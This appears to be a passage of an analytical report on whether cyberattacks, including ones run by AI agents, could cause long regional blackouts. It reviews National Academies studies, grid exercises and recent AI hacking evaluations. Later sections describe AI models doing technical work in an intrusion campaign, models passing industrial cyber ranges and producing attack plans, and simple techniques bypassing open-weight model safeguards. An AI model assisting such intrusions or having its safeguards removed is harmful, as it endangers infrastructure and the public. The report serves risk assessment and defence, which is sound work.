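In 2012 the National Research Council concluded that a carefully planned terrorist attack could cut large regions off from the high-voltage grid's supply for "weeks or even months". It expected terrorists to destroy equipment physically, and in the same summary it called cyberattacks "unlikely to cause extended outages". People who cite the report as evidence that hacking alone could cause a months-long outage get its conclusion backwards, perhaps because the sentence about a terrorist attack doesn't specify a physical one.

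The news release made this mistake easier to make. It repeats the figure of weeks or months and warns that control systems are vulnerable to cyberattack, but it omits the judgement that hacking alone is unlikely to cause an extended outage. The Congressional Research Service quoted both findings in its 2018 report on grid cybersecurity.

The news release also describes the attack as "blacking out" large regions for that long, which is stronger than the committee's own wording. Elsewhere in the summary, the committee expected the power system in a large region to be "at least partially disabled". In a passage that the National Academies quoted in 2017, the committee wrote that an attack on key substations would result in "rolling blackouts over a wide area" until crews repaired them. In a shortage of that kind, most customers have power most of the time.

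A 90-day blackout of all of Region R would total 90 outage-days. If operators restarted the grid in three days and then left a fifth of demand unserved for the other 87, the total would be about 20.

The committee also put the possible cost of an attack at hundreds of billions of dollars, or perhaps a few percent of GDP, which was then $12.5 trillion. It based this on the high cost of past blackouts but showed no calculation. As a rough check, 2 percent of GDP is $250 billion, which is 25 to 62 times the published cost estimates for the 2003 blackout. That blackout was equivalent to about one day without power for 50 million people. At the same cost per day, an area of that size would have to go entirely without power for roughly four to nine weeks to reach $250 billion. The committee's figure is therefore consistent with a total blackout lasting weeks, but rolling blackouts would have to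 continue much longer to cost as much.

### A judgement from 2007

The committee finished its work in the fall of 2007. Its sponsor, the Department of Homeland Security, classified the whole report and cleared it only in the fall of 2012, after the Research Council formally asked for a new review. The presidents of two of the academies wrote in a foreword that the key findings were still "highly relevant".

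That was easier to defend for physical attack than for hacking. Large transformers were still hard to replace in 2012, as they are now. The evidence on control systems was already several years old, and included a 2000 survey of utilities and a 2006 list of common weaknesses. The National Research Council knew of no successful hostile cyberattack on the systems that run a power grid. It accepted that someone who reprogrammed protective relays could do considerable physical harm to some equipment, but believed that outsiders could no longer reach those relays on most major systems.

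Much of this changed after 2007. In 2010 researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that had damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, and in 2015 and 2016 hackers cut off power to customers in Ukraine. By 2021 another committee considered a defended perimeter inadequate protection for control systems on its own. The 2012 judgement on hacking may still be right, but it needs support from newer evidence.

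### Why restoration time was "unclear" in 2017

The second committee studied large-area, long-duration outages, whether caused by storms, earthquakes, operator errors or attacks. It plotted these causes by how much warning operators get and how long recovery may take. An earthquake might give several seconds of warning, while a cyberattack might give none or might come after intruders have waited inside the system for months.

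The National Academies found that many cyberattacks would do no major physical damage, although sophisticated attackers might cause some, and that "just how long it would take to restore is unclear". This neither confirms nor withdraws the 2012 judgement. The committee also listed cyberattack among the possible causes of large, long outages, but its threshold for a long outage was only three days. A four-day regional blackout would qualify, yet it would be far shorter than the weeks or months in the 2012 report.

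The committee's most useful contribution was to separate damage to equipment from damage to the computers that monitor and control it:

| Equipment | Monitoring and control | Example | What slows recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly intact | Working | most cascading failures | restarting power plants |
| Mostly intact | Damaged | many cyberattacks | finding out what works and operating it by hand |
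| Damaged | Working | an attack on transformers | repairs and spare parts |
| Damaged | Damaged | a coordinated attack, or a major hurricane | all of these |

The last row covers the combination that worried the 2012 committee, in which hacking magnifies a physical attack. Region R shows that hacking could increase the extent of an outage much more than its length. If saboteurs suddenly disconnect 10 GW of power plants, 3.5 million people lose power when load shedding works, but all 25 million lose it if hackers have already disabled load shedding.

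The effect on duration is smaller. If hackers doubled the three-day restart in the 18-month example, the total would rise only from 112 outage-days to about 114. Those three extra days of total blackout could be deadly, but the destroyed equipment would still account for nearly all of the unserved energy.

### Why the 2021 committee concentrated on hacking

The National Academies' third committee focused mainly on cyber risk in the security chapter of *The Future of Electric Power in the United States* (2021), partly because the two earlier committees had already covered physical attack in detail. It saw no apparent change in the physical threat over the previous few years and warned readers not to neglect it. It did not rank hacking as the more likely cause of a months-long outage. Its assessment of the physical threat predates the December 2022 attacks on substations in North Carolina.

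Changes to the grid had also given attackers more ways in. Utilities had connected more of their control equipment to outside networks, suppliers and cloud services, and customers had installed internet-connected devices that no utility controls.

The committee also had more evidence than its predecessor in 2007. Besides Ukraine, it cited two American cases. In one, an attacker made firewalls restart at a small control centre and several generating sites, interrupting communications for less than five minutes at a time. In the other, operators at a gas compression facility lost some of their readings to ransomware but never lost control of the facility. These cases support the assumption that attackers can get in, but they are not evidence that an outage would last for weeks.

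The chapter does not estimate how long a cyberattack could keep a region without power. The closest it comes is a 2019 US intelligence judgement that China could cause localised, temporary disruption, such as shutting down a gas pipeline for days to weeks. The committee chose not to review the most capable attackers in detail, partly because much of what governments know about them is secret, so the lack of an estimate is no reason to assume that the outage would be short.

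### The missing simulation

The 2021 committee considered how secure the grid is and wrote that "there are no models or sufficient data that can answer this question today". It called for simulations that represent the grid's computers and its physical equipment together.

The five-line example in Region R shows what a combined simulation could add. Operators there can stop the cascade by shifting some generation from west to east, if they have time and can see the overload. A physical model with an ideal operator therefore predicts no outage. A model of the computer network might show that the attacker can open two breakers and falsify a display, but not how this affects the power supply. A combined simulation could include operators who trust the false display, miss the overload and let the region split, leaving between 3 million and 25 million people without power.

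Speakers at the committee's 2019 workshop disagreed about how close such tools were, according to the National Academies' *Communications, Cyber Resilience, and the Future of the U.S. Electric Power System* (2020). Robert Lee, head of the security company Dragos, thought good models existed for predictable scenarios and their secondary effects. Michael Hyland of the American Public Power Association, which represents municipal utilities, wanted more research on modeling malicious attacks. Both may be right, because a repeat of the 2015 attack in Ukraine is much easier to model than a worst case nobody has seen.

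Missing data would limit even a good model, because an analyst can't simulate an attack on equipment that its owner doesn't know about. In a 2019 survey of organisations with industrial control systems, cited by the National Academies, only 45 percent of respondents said they had identified and inventoried their control devices.

### Whether differences between utilities help

American utilities built their control systems separately, so the systems vary widely. The 2021 committee considered this variety an unintended protection, since an attack designed for one utility may not work on another. But Marc Child, a workshop participant, warned that federal security standards were making utilities' defences more alike. Utilities also depend on a fairly small group of suppliers. The committee did not measure how many utilities share the same weakness, and an analyst would need that number to estimate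 the size of a common-mode failure.

The same variety could slow recovery. Line crews from other states can repair a storm-damaged grid because much of the equipment is standard, but computer specialists from another utility may find a control system that looks little like their own.

The 2021 committee concluded that standards and spending favoured preventing attacks over detecting and recovering from them, leaving utilities "ill-equipped" to handle an attack efficiently. The committee was also concerned with how to rebuild the computers themselves, possibly while the attackers still had access. Its conclusion therefore conflicts less than it first appears with FERC's 2017 study, in which operators expected to manage without SCADA.

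Lee told the workshop that too few companies investigate whether an incident had a cyber cause. At a Saudi industrial site in 2017, staff first mistook an attack for a maintenance problem, which gave the attackers a second chance. In the restart model of Region R, a second strike doubled the outage.

### Unfinished recommendations

The 2021 committee found that "a number of" the recommendations from 2012 and 2017 "have not been implemented and are still relevant". The committee didn't name them in that finding, but the reports show slow progress on several that affect recovery time.

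In 2012 the National Research Council proposed treating some utility workers as first responders, so that police would not keep them away from damaged substations. By 2017 the idea had stalled because of concerns about legal liability and fears that crews would have to leave grid work for other emergencies. The National Academies again asked for formal agreements on access and noted that investigators might also treat hacked computers as evidence.

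The 2012 committee also recommended stockpiling replacement transformers, and this effort went somewhat better. The National Academies saw only limited progress in 2017, but by 2021 the industry had enlarged its reserves.

Utilities also lack an agreed way to measure resilience, meaning how well a grid limits a major outage and recovers from it. The National Academies warned in 2017 that relying on ordinary reliability statistics leads to too little investment in protection against rare, large outages. In 2021 there was still no standard measure of resilience. Without one, a utility may struggle to convince its regulator that customers should pay for protection against an event that has never happened.

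The 2012 committee also urged utilities to make sure enough plants could restart without outside power. NERC's 2025 survey found that many companies still lack firm fuel contracts for their black-start units, so this work is unfinished.

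## What grid attack exercises can and cannot show

The National Academies wanted simulations that combine the grid's computers with its physical equipment. Exercises add the people who would have to respond. The largest is GridEx, which NERC has held every other November since 2011 through its information-sharing centre, E-ISAC. For two days, utilities, gas and telecommunications companies and government agencies in the United States and Canada respond to a simulated attack that combines hacking with physical sabotage. Afterwards, executives and senior officials meet separately, in a session called the executive tabletop, to discuss decisions that no utility could make alone.

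The real grid keeps running normally during an exercise. Players learn about the attack from "injects", prepared messages that a control team sends out in sequence. An inject might report ransomware in an office or rifle fire at a substation. Security Magazine lists both among the events in past scenarios.

### A script finished seven weeks early

E-ISAC writes the core scenario, and planners at each organisation adapt it to their own system. PJM (2025), which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, published its planning calendar for the latest round. Planners first met on 29 May, and participants had to submit their injects by 5 September. The injects were final after 30 September, seven weeks before play began on 18 November.

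The size of the simulated outage is therefore mostly an input to the exercise. A script that blacks out three states is no evidence that an attack could do so, just as a fire drill is no evidence of how easily a building would burn. It is easy to mistake what the planners assumed for what the exercise showed. For example, planners wrote both drones and the resulting power cuts into the GridEx VIII scenario, but SkySafe, a company that sells drone detection, wrote in *Modernize Energy Grid Security with These 5 Takeaways from GridEx VIII* (2026) that "the exercise showed that drones can be used to coordinate attacks".

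Planners also have reasons to prefer an outage of a certain size, regardless of what real attackers could do. If the outage is too small, most participants have nothing to practise, but if the whole grid goes down at once, operators cannot practise load shedding or rerouting power.

Still, the script is a form of expert judgement, like the one the specialists gave on *Business Blackout*. Local planners know their own equipment, so they probably agree to include only failures that they consider possible. But the scenario is weak evidence, because the planners' task in GridEx is to provide a hard test rather than a likely event.

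Some companies also run the exercise on training simulators, which calculate how the grid responds and so can calculate the size of the outage. Jesse Sythe, who now manages GridEx, used to build simulator scenarios for a control centre in Connecticut, according to Gate 15's *E-ISAC’s Jesse Sythe on GridEx, Resilience, Fromage, and MTV!* (2026). If the script removes 10 GW of power plants from Region R, a planner working on paper could assume that the whole region loses power, while a simulator that includes load shedding might show only 3.5 million people losing it.

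A simulator can therefore provide some evidence of how far a failure would spread, but only from initial failures that somebody chose. The spread also depends on demand. PJM's companies saved the state of their grid at 6 a.m. on 4 September, when demand is normally well below that of a hot afternoon. Unless trainers raised the demand, the simulated grid had more spare capacity than it would have on the worst day. The injects were also frozen weeks earlier, so the simulated attackers could not change their plans when operators did well.

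### The 2025 round

GridEx VIII took place on 18 and 19 November 2025, with the executive session on 20 November. SkySafe puts attendance at 378 organisations and more than 28,000 people, compared with Utility Dive's figures of 234 organisations and 2,000 people for 2013. In between, the number of organisations fell at two exercises in a row, to 252 in 2023, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Flags Communication, Coordination in GridEx VII Report*. E-ISAC offered smaller exercise packages for 2025, which may have brought some utilities back.

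The scenario's attacker was a hostile state. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) mentions a sporting event, drones and military threats, and SkySafe also mentions disrupted telecommunications. Unmanned Airspace's *NERC* reports that in the executive session's scenario, several drones attacked a nuclear power station's switchyard and a transformer station, "resulting in extensive load shed".

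NERC released its report on 2 March 2026. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* reprints three of its recommendations:

- Military bases and the companies that supply them should agree on how much power the bases need and what threatens it.
- Reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid across whole regions, and the council through which utility executives deal with the government should make sure they can keep talking in a large emergency.
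- The American and Canadian governments should work out with industry which counter-drone technology is legal to use, and what help they would provide.

An exercise can uncover real problems even when its outage is scripted, as the recommendation on drones shows. NERC's Kimberly Mielcarek told Utility Dive that utilities can engage drones "only after they are safely on the ground, which is often too late". American aviation rules treat a drone like any other aircraft, so utilities fear penalties if they bring one down. That problem would exist whether the drones cut off 100 MW or 10,000 MW. The recommendation on military bases affects restoration, because operators who can reconnect only a few customers at first need to know which ones to reconnect.

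### The same lesson every time

Communication has come up repeatedly over the past decade, as summaries by NERC, the American Public Power Association and Daily Energy Insider show.

| Round | Lessons that participants or organisers stressed |
|---|---|
| GridEx III, 2015 | communication was the most important factor in the response |
| GridEx V, 2019 | emergency plans should allow for working with every level of government |
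| GridEx VI, 2021 | electricity and gas companies should coordinate more closely |
| GridEx VII, 2023 | the industry needs backup voice and data links, and plans for long disruptions to energy markets |
| GridEx VIII, 2025 | coordinators and industry leaders need to stay in contact |

One explanation is that the problem is hard to fix. Each round brings in different people, attackers have more ways to disrupt telecommunications, and no single company controls all the links. Another is that GridEx consists largely of people sending each other messages, so it is good at finding faults in their communication. A tabletop exercise will not reveal that a black-start unit's fuel line has frozen or that a substation's batteries are flat. NERC learned of missing fuel contracts by surveying the companies, and the Texas units failed in an actual storm.

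Participants may be acting on the lessons even though the same ones recur. After the 2023 round, E-ISAC's chief executive, Manny Cancel, told reporters that lessons are of no use "if we don’t put them into practice". Daily Energy Insider reported that several companies had already started doing so. But a list of actions under way doesn't show how many hours they would cut from an outage.

Exercises also test mutual aid only in part. GridEx V included the Cyber Mutual Assistance Program, through which utilities lend each other computer specialists. An exercise can test whether a company knows whom to call and whether its lawyers will let outsiders into its network. It is harder to test whether enough specialists would be available if 50 companies called on the same day. Similarly, participants can agree in an afternoon to share a spare transformer, but they don't have to move the 400-tonne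 unit.

### Restarting a small grid under attack

The American defence research agency DARPA went further and had people restart real equipment. In 2016 it set up the RADICS programme to develop tools for a black start during a cyberattack (DARPA, 2021). Daily Energy Insider reported that the goal was to restore service within seven days of a major attack.

DARPA tested the tools on Plum Island, a federal research site off Long Island, where it could isolate part of the local grid. E&E News' *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test* describes tests of seven research projects on live 13.2-kilovolt lines. A participant's account published by Sophos lists 18 substations, two power sources, and two utilities, each with its own control centre. The substations were miniatures built to work like real ones, with extra safeguards for their operators.

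The best-documented trial ran from 1 to 7 November 2018 and involved at least 100 people (Edwards, 2018, *DARPA Mimics Power Grid Cyber Attack Through 'Black Start' Exercise*). In the scenario, a cyberattack had left the whole country without power for weeks. According to Defense One (2018), one utility still had power, and the teams had to extend it, substation by substation, to an important site while keeping that utility free of malware. The two mock utilities also had to synchronise their systems, a step for which real grids have few trained specialists.

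The attacks continued during the restart. Newman (2018) reported that one tripped the breakers in all seven of the grid's low-voltage substations. The power went out, and the teams had to start over.

Hackers can also make the screens show that the power is on when it is off. Law in Action's *The Nightmare of Keeping the Lights On* quotes a DARPA warning that an entire area could then stay dark because nobody thinks it needs restoring. Several of the tools were meant to solve this problem. According to T&D World, the association of American rural electric cooperatives tested one that combines sensors with network monitoring and does not depend on the utility's normal communications.

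These trials are better evidence than FERC's 2017 study that operators can restart a grid during a cyberattack, because the operators in that study only described what they would do. The trials also support including a second strike in a restoration model, as in the Region R example.

These exercises are much weaker evidence of how long a national restart would take. The trial lasted seven days because DARPA scheduled it that way, and seven days was also the programme's target. Neither figure is a measured restart time, so neither supports the British estimate of up to seven days. Walter Weiss, who ran the programme, told E&E News that the organisers pushed the tools to their limits and "then we beat them back down", so a restart time from Plum Island would depend partly on how hard Weiss decided to make the exercise.

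The test grid also had only 18 miniature substations, while a national restart would involve many thousands of full-sized ones. Its short 13.2-kilovolt lines avoided some of the difficulties of a transmission grid, where long, lightly loaded lines push the voltage up and large power plants can take many hours to start. The island had no city full of cold houses that would draw twice their normal power when reconnected.

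### Turning an exercise into numbers

Later Liberty Eclipse exercises let utility staff practise against attacks on working equipment. Idaho National Laboratory says the organisers collect data to help utilities evaluate their performance. To estimate how long an outage would last, an analyst would need some of the same data expressed instead as times and failure rates for each step of a restart.

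| What the model needs | How an exercise could measure it | Why it matters in Region R |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reconnect a block of customers by hand | crews do the same task with and without SCADA | doubling it extends the restart from 46 to 86 hours |
| Time to clean a substation's computers | technicians work on test equipment that organisers have infected | at 100 substations a day, cleaning all 500 takes five days |
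| Chance that a black-start unit fails | owners start the unit without warning and power the next plant | a failure delays every later step on that path |
| Time to notice a false reading | organisers falsify some displays on a simulator | operators may reconnect customers to an overloaded island |

Even a small number of trials would help. Suppose ten crews in Region R take an average of 30 minutes to reconnect a block by hand, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average is about 23 to 37 minutes. With those times, the restart model gives a full restart in 67 to 104 hours, or 2.2 to 3.3 outage-days. The range is still wide, but it is based on measurements instead of the assumption that manual work doubles the time.

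Results in a real attack would probably be worse than in an exercise, because companies choose whether to take part and their crews know the date, arrive rested and can find the right keys. Organisers could reduce this bias by calling some crews out without notice, at night, and recording how long they take to reach the substation. They should also count a failed step as a failure, instead of resetting the equipment and recording only the successful attempt.

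The exercise would also need to last long enough. PJM offered its operators training credit for up to about 16 hours of GridEx VIII. If Region R's operators restarted their grid in real time, with cold equipment slowing them down, they would have reconnected only about 5 percent of demand after 16 hours. Planners can skip to a later stage, but the result then depends partly on what they assume about the skipped hours. For a restoration model, it would be better to time different teams on separate stages and combine the results.

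An exercise could even produce evidence about the first step of an estimate, which GridEx's planners decide in advance. A utility could give independent testers an isolated copy of its control network and a fixed amount of time and money, with no script. The number of simulated substations they reached would then be a result of the exercise. It would apply only to that utility, since another company's network may be better or worse defended. But if the same testers worked through copies from several utilities, the flaws they found in more than one would help an analyst estimate how many companies a common-mode failure could affect.

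## Judging whether AI-coordinated attacks change the worst case

AI agents are AI models that use software tools and work through long tasks with little supervision. In an AI-coordinated attack, agents would do much of the hacking at many sites at once. This could greatly change some inputs to an outage estimate and barely change others.

| Question | What AI could change | What AI leaves alone |
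|---|---|---|
| What fails first? | how many sites attackers reach, and how well the attack suits each site's equipment | how much power each site supplies |
| How far does the failure spread? | whether the losses come at the same moment | inertia, reserves and line limits |
| What is destroyed? | how many sites attackers understand well enough to damage | the number of spare transformers and the wait for new ones |
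| How fast does power return? | how often attackers strike again during the restart | equipment that crews can operate by hand |
| What does it cost? | little, except through the other answers | the value of each kilowatt-hour |

Timing alone can decide whether anyone in Region R loses power. If plants producing 10 GW all stop at once, between 3.5 million and 25 million people lose power, depending on whether load shedding works. If the same plants stop one after another over a day, operators have time to start the rest of the spare generation, and the remaining 50 GW still meets demand. Human attackers can also agree on a time to strike, so AI would help them more with getting enough sites ready by then.

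Once the plants have stopped, the frequency falls at the same rate whether people or AI agents stopped them. AI might help attackers pick a more damaging combination of sites, but Sundar, Mastin and colleagues found that better knowledge of their test grid added little to an attack on many components.

Repeated attacks could lengthen the outage. An undisturbed restart costs Region R 1.49 outage-days when cold equipment slows it down. Suppose attackers have a probability q of blacking out the region again each time a restart is nearly complete. The average outage is then

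1.49 ÷ (1 − q) outage-days,

or about 3 outage-days if q is 50 percent and 15 if it is 90 percent. Agents could keep this up for longer than a tired human team. But after the first failed restart, operators could cut off the control networks and work by hand. A manual restart takes 2.73 outage-days, which would bring the total to 4.2, provided the region has enough crews.

### Forty separate attempts or one shared flaw

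Suppose attackers try to switch off 40 of Region R's power plants, each producing 250 MW, and have a 40 percent chance of success at each. If the outcomes are independent, success at one plant doesn't make success at another more likely, and the number of plants lost follows the binomial distribution:

mean = 40 × 0.4 = 16 plants, or 4 GW

standard deviation = √(40 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 3.1 plants, or about 0.8 GW

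The attackers will usually stop between 10 and 22 plants. Their chance of stopping all 40 is 0.4⁴⁰, or about 1 in 8 quadrillion.

Now suppose that all 40 plants use the same control product, and that whether the attackers can stop them depends on a single flaw in it. The average loss is still 4 GW, but the attackers now have a 40 percent chance of stopping every plant, which would remove all 10 GW at once, and a 60 percent chance of stopping none. The table also includes a case between these two, and two in which the attackers succeed more often at separate sites. Its last column uses 6 GW because that is twice the region's fast reserve.

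| Attack on Region R | Average loss | Standard deviation | Chance of losing at least 6 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 plants, independent, 40 percent chance at each | 4 GW | 0.8 GW | under 1 percent |
| Five products, each used at eight plants, with a 40 percent chance for each product | 4 GW | 2.2 GW | 32 percent |
| One flaw shared by all 40 plants | 4 GW | 4.9 GW | 40 percent |
| 40 plants, independent, 80 percent chance at each | 8 GW | 0.6 GW | over 99 percent |
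| 80 plants, independent, 40 percent chance at each | 8 GW | 1.1 GW | over 97 percent |

The first three attacks stop the same amount of generation on average but cut off different numbers of people, because the reserve covers the first 3 GW. Independent attempts on 40 plants cut off about 500,000 people on average. An attack through the shared flaw cuts off nobody 60 percent of the time and 3.5 million people otherwise, an average of 1.4 million. If load shedding fails as well, all 25 million could lose power. Doubling either the chance of success or the number of plants raises the average loss from independent attempts to 8 GW, which cuts off about 2.5 million people, five times as many as before.

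AI could also correlate the outcomes of attacks on plants whose equipment has nothing in common. If the same AI model carries out the attack at every plant, its abilities affect every outcome. Suppose an analyst thinks the model is equally likely to succeed at 75 percent of the plants or at only 5 percent. The average chance of success at each plant is still 40 percent and the average loss is still 4 GW, but the standard deviation of the loss rises to 3.5 GW, and the chance of losing at least 6 GW is 49 percent. An estimate that treats the plants as independent would put that chance below 1 percent.

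AI therefore matters most where it turns separate, unlike sites into a common-mode failure, or where it makes many separate successes cheap.

### What AI agents have done so far

The nearest real case is a campaign against nine Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), an unidentified attacker used models from the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI for much of the technical work and stole large amounts of data. At one victim, a city's water utility, the AI model identified a system that led to the industrial controls and explained its importance to the attacker, who hadn't been looking for it. The attempt to reach the controls failed, and the security company Dragos found no evidence that the attacker saw them.

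This campaign shows that AI can help one attacker break into many organisations in a few months. But the attacker got into office networks and reached no control systems. The partly automated attack in Poland that same December did reach at least 30 energy sites, but nobody lost power.

Researchers have tested AI agents more systematically on simulated networks called cyber ranges. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has one range that represents an industrial control system. In April 2026, The Decoder reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had failed to complete it. The model got stuck in the simulated office network, so the test did not show how well it would have handled the control equipment. A newer version then finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

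That 30 percent isn't directly comparable to the 40 percent in the Region R example, because AISI started the model with a foothold in an undefended network. If attackers had a 20 percent chance of breaking in at each plant and a 30 percent chance of finishing from there, each attempt would have a 6 percent chance of success. Forty attempts would stop an average of 2.4 plants, with a combined output of 0.6 GW, which the fast reserve would easily cover.

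That result could change if attacks were easy to repeat. If each attempt succeeded or failed independently, ten attempts at each plant would raise the chance of success there from 6 to 46 percent. The real increase would be smaller, because at some plants whatever stopped the first attempt would stop the rest, and each failed attempt gives defenders another chance to notice.

AISI also measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, judged by how long they take human experts. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly sixfold a year. Two newer models then exceeded the trend. But the tasks test separate skills, and the longest takes an expert 12 hours, so the trend doesn't show how soon an agent could manage months of work across many companies.

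A test by the security company Frenos comes closer to the engineering side of an attack. In *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, Sabin (2026) reports that Frenos gave ten models information about simulated industrial targets and asked them for complete attack plans, 2,520 times in all. Three models produced a successful plan about 90 percent of the time. Three others, which Frenos considered frontier models, did so 18 to 32 percent of the time. Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the gap reflects ability or a tendency to refuse such requests. The test also covered only planning, and a plan that looks right can still fail at a plant whose equipment differs from its documents.

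### How far behind the freely available models are

Developers of closed models can refuse requests, monitor users and ban accounts, but anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private. The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is therefore roughly how long defenders have before others can use the same abilities without restrictions.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Months behind |
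|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | several | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 4 to 5 |

The first two rows come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and the third from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI. The last follows from release dates in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October and has been downloadable since November, while Claude Mythos 5 came out in June. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same. The differences between the rows are small enough that the choice of tests could explain them.

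The ranges in AISI's December test have stronger security than its earlier ones, which addresses one criticism of those. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first new range includes antivirus software on every machine, and puts AISI's cost per successful run at about $42. Neither model completed the hardest range.

Safeguards on open-weight models may not slow attackers much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. They published the result for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its own tests of open-weight models.

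This delay affects the size of the worst outage less than it may seem, because the largest attack would probably come from a government, which can hire engineers and may have closed models of its own. Open-weight models mainly increase the number of other groups that could attempt a serious attack, so they could make a large outage more likely without increasing the size of the worst one.

### Holding many sites at once

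Breaking into 40 plants over several years is of little use for a simultaneous attack if defenders have already removed the attackers from most of them. On average,

sites held at once = sites entered per month × months before defenders remove the attackers.

Suppose attackers in Region R can stop every 250 MW plant they hold, and load shedding works.

| Plants entered per month | Months before removal | Plants held | Power lost | People cut off |
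|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 3 GW | none |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 9 GW | 3 million |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 4.5 GW | 750,000 |

In the second row, AI triples the attackers' pace. This turns a harmless attack into one that causes a serious outage, because losing the first 12 plants only uses up the reserve. In the third row, defenders find intruders in half the time, which reduces the number of people who lose power by three quarters.

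None of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives a value for either input on a real grid. Cyber ranges measure what happens inside one network, and the rate from the Mexican campaign is for government offices. Attackers could remain in a network for a long time before they are removed, because fewer than 10 percent of industrial control networks worldwide have network monitoring, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, which summarises findings by Dragos. In most of the incidents Dragos handled in 2025 that began with only a hunch, nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack.

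### The case that engineers were the bottleneck

People who expect AI to raise the worst case can point out that attackers have usually had the will to damage industrial sites but lacked people who understand the machinery. Help Net Security contrasts two attacks on Israeli targets. At a food plant, an intruder who understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors, and engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system, partly because the replacements didn't match the originals. In the other attack, malicious software written for water plants deleted itself because of a programming error, and the part meant to cause damage was unfinished.

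The same shortage limits attacks on the grid. The 2015 attack on three Ukrainian companies took about 19 months to prepare. If preparing an attack on one unfamiliar site takes five specialists six months, preparing attacks on 40 different sites would take 100 person-years, which few organisations could spare. If AI did 90 percent of that work, five people could finish it in two years. The differences between utilities, which the National Academies considered an unintended protection, would then protect them much less.

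Some practitioners think this is already happening. In TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, one worries that AI can take in publicly available technical drawings and process manuals, so that anyone determined enough could learn how a plant's controls work. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that AI "doesn't have the problem with patience". He also said Frenos used a fairly simple setup and that better tools could have improved the models' results.

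AI may also make shared flaws cheaper to exploit. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, after the developers had published the fixes but before users received them. Grid control products are much harder to obtain and test than a browser. But if AI can also exploit a flaw in a product used at 40 plants, attackers would pay to develop the exploit once instead of 40 times.

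### The case that the outage still has limits

Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that AI would cause a months-long national blackout. A model that can read a plant's manuals may not have information about later changes to the plant. Attackers can't rehearse on most real sites without risking discovery, because industrial systems can react badly to unexpected commands. Some equipment has no network connection. If a quarter of the 40 plants in Region R were out of reach for that reason, even a perfect AI model could stop no more than 7.5 GW.

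The duration of the outage has firmer limits than its extent. If the attackers only switch plants off, crews can restart them, by hand if necessary. Even if the attackers wrecked all 40 plants, Region R could still just meet its demand. They would have to wreck 80 to cause a 20 percent shortage. If they had a 40 percent chance of wrecking each of 80 plants, they would destroy 8 GW of capacity on average, and the region could still supply everyone after the restart. A months-long outage therefore requires lasting damage at many sites, through either a flaw the plants share or a very high success rate.

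Defenders also have AI, and the developers of closed models have given some of them early access. Anthropic gave selected defenders Mythos Preview before attackers had similar models, and according to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If all 40 plants share a flaw, the same fix works at each of them, so one defender who discovers the flaw can protect them all.

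But a known flaw stays in a power plant until the operator fixes it. Sabin notes that many operators lack staff and money, and that testing or upgrading their systems can itself interrupt essential services. If 40 plants share a flaw and 30 install the supplier's fix within six months, the largest loss falls from 10 GW to 2.5 GW, which the fast reserve can cover. If only 10 install it, the attackers can still stop 7.5 GW. New programmes from the White House, AI companies and security organisations aim to help operators with the cost.

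The arguments about labour and limits mostly concern different steps. The labour argument is convincing about how many sites attackers could reach, though nobody has shown that AI can do the engineering on a real grid. The argument about limits is convincing about how long an outage would last. Together they suggest that AI should raise estimates of how many people could lose power in one attack more than it raises estimates of how long they would be without it. AI would lengthen an outage most if it helped attackers damage equipment at many different kinds of site, but there is little public evidence on whether it can.

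### What the warnings of late 2026 rest on

In November 2026, a string of outages hit American banks, airports and technology companies, and public concern about a huge cyberattack grew. American officials said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or malicious. In *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026), the security expert Emerson Brooking warns that AI tools let more attackers find and exploit weaknesses, "potentially against hundreds of targets at once". William Banks, a law professor, says customers would wait "days or weeks" for a repair after a successful attack on part of the grid.

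Both statements are expert opinion. Brooking's hundreds of targets could be offices, hospitals or websites, and breaking into them might not cut off any electricity. The low end of Banks's range is consistent with the restart times of past blackouts, and the high end with heavy damage. Skinner also cites a 2018 study by the infrastructure council NIAC, which examined the effects of a power outage "beyond modern experience". The study predates today's AI agents and isn't evidence that they could cause such an outage.

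Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also warned that month that AI will sooner or later cause its own Chernobyl-style catastrophe (Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*). Hinton's expertise is in AI, so his warning carries more weight on how capable AI could become than on how a grid would respond. In June, the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies, from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had made the more limited claim that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats (Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). The evidence from cyber ranges supports most of that claim, but the agencies didn't mention the size of an outage.

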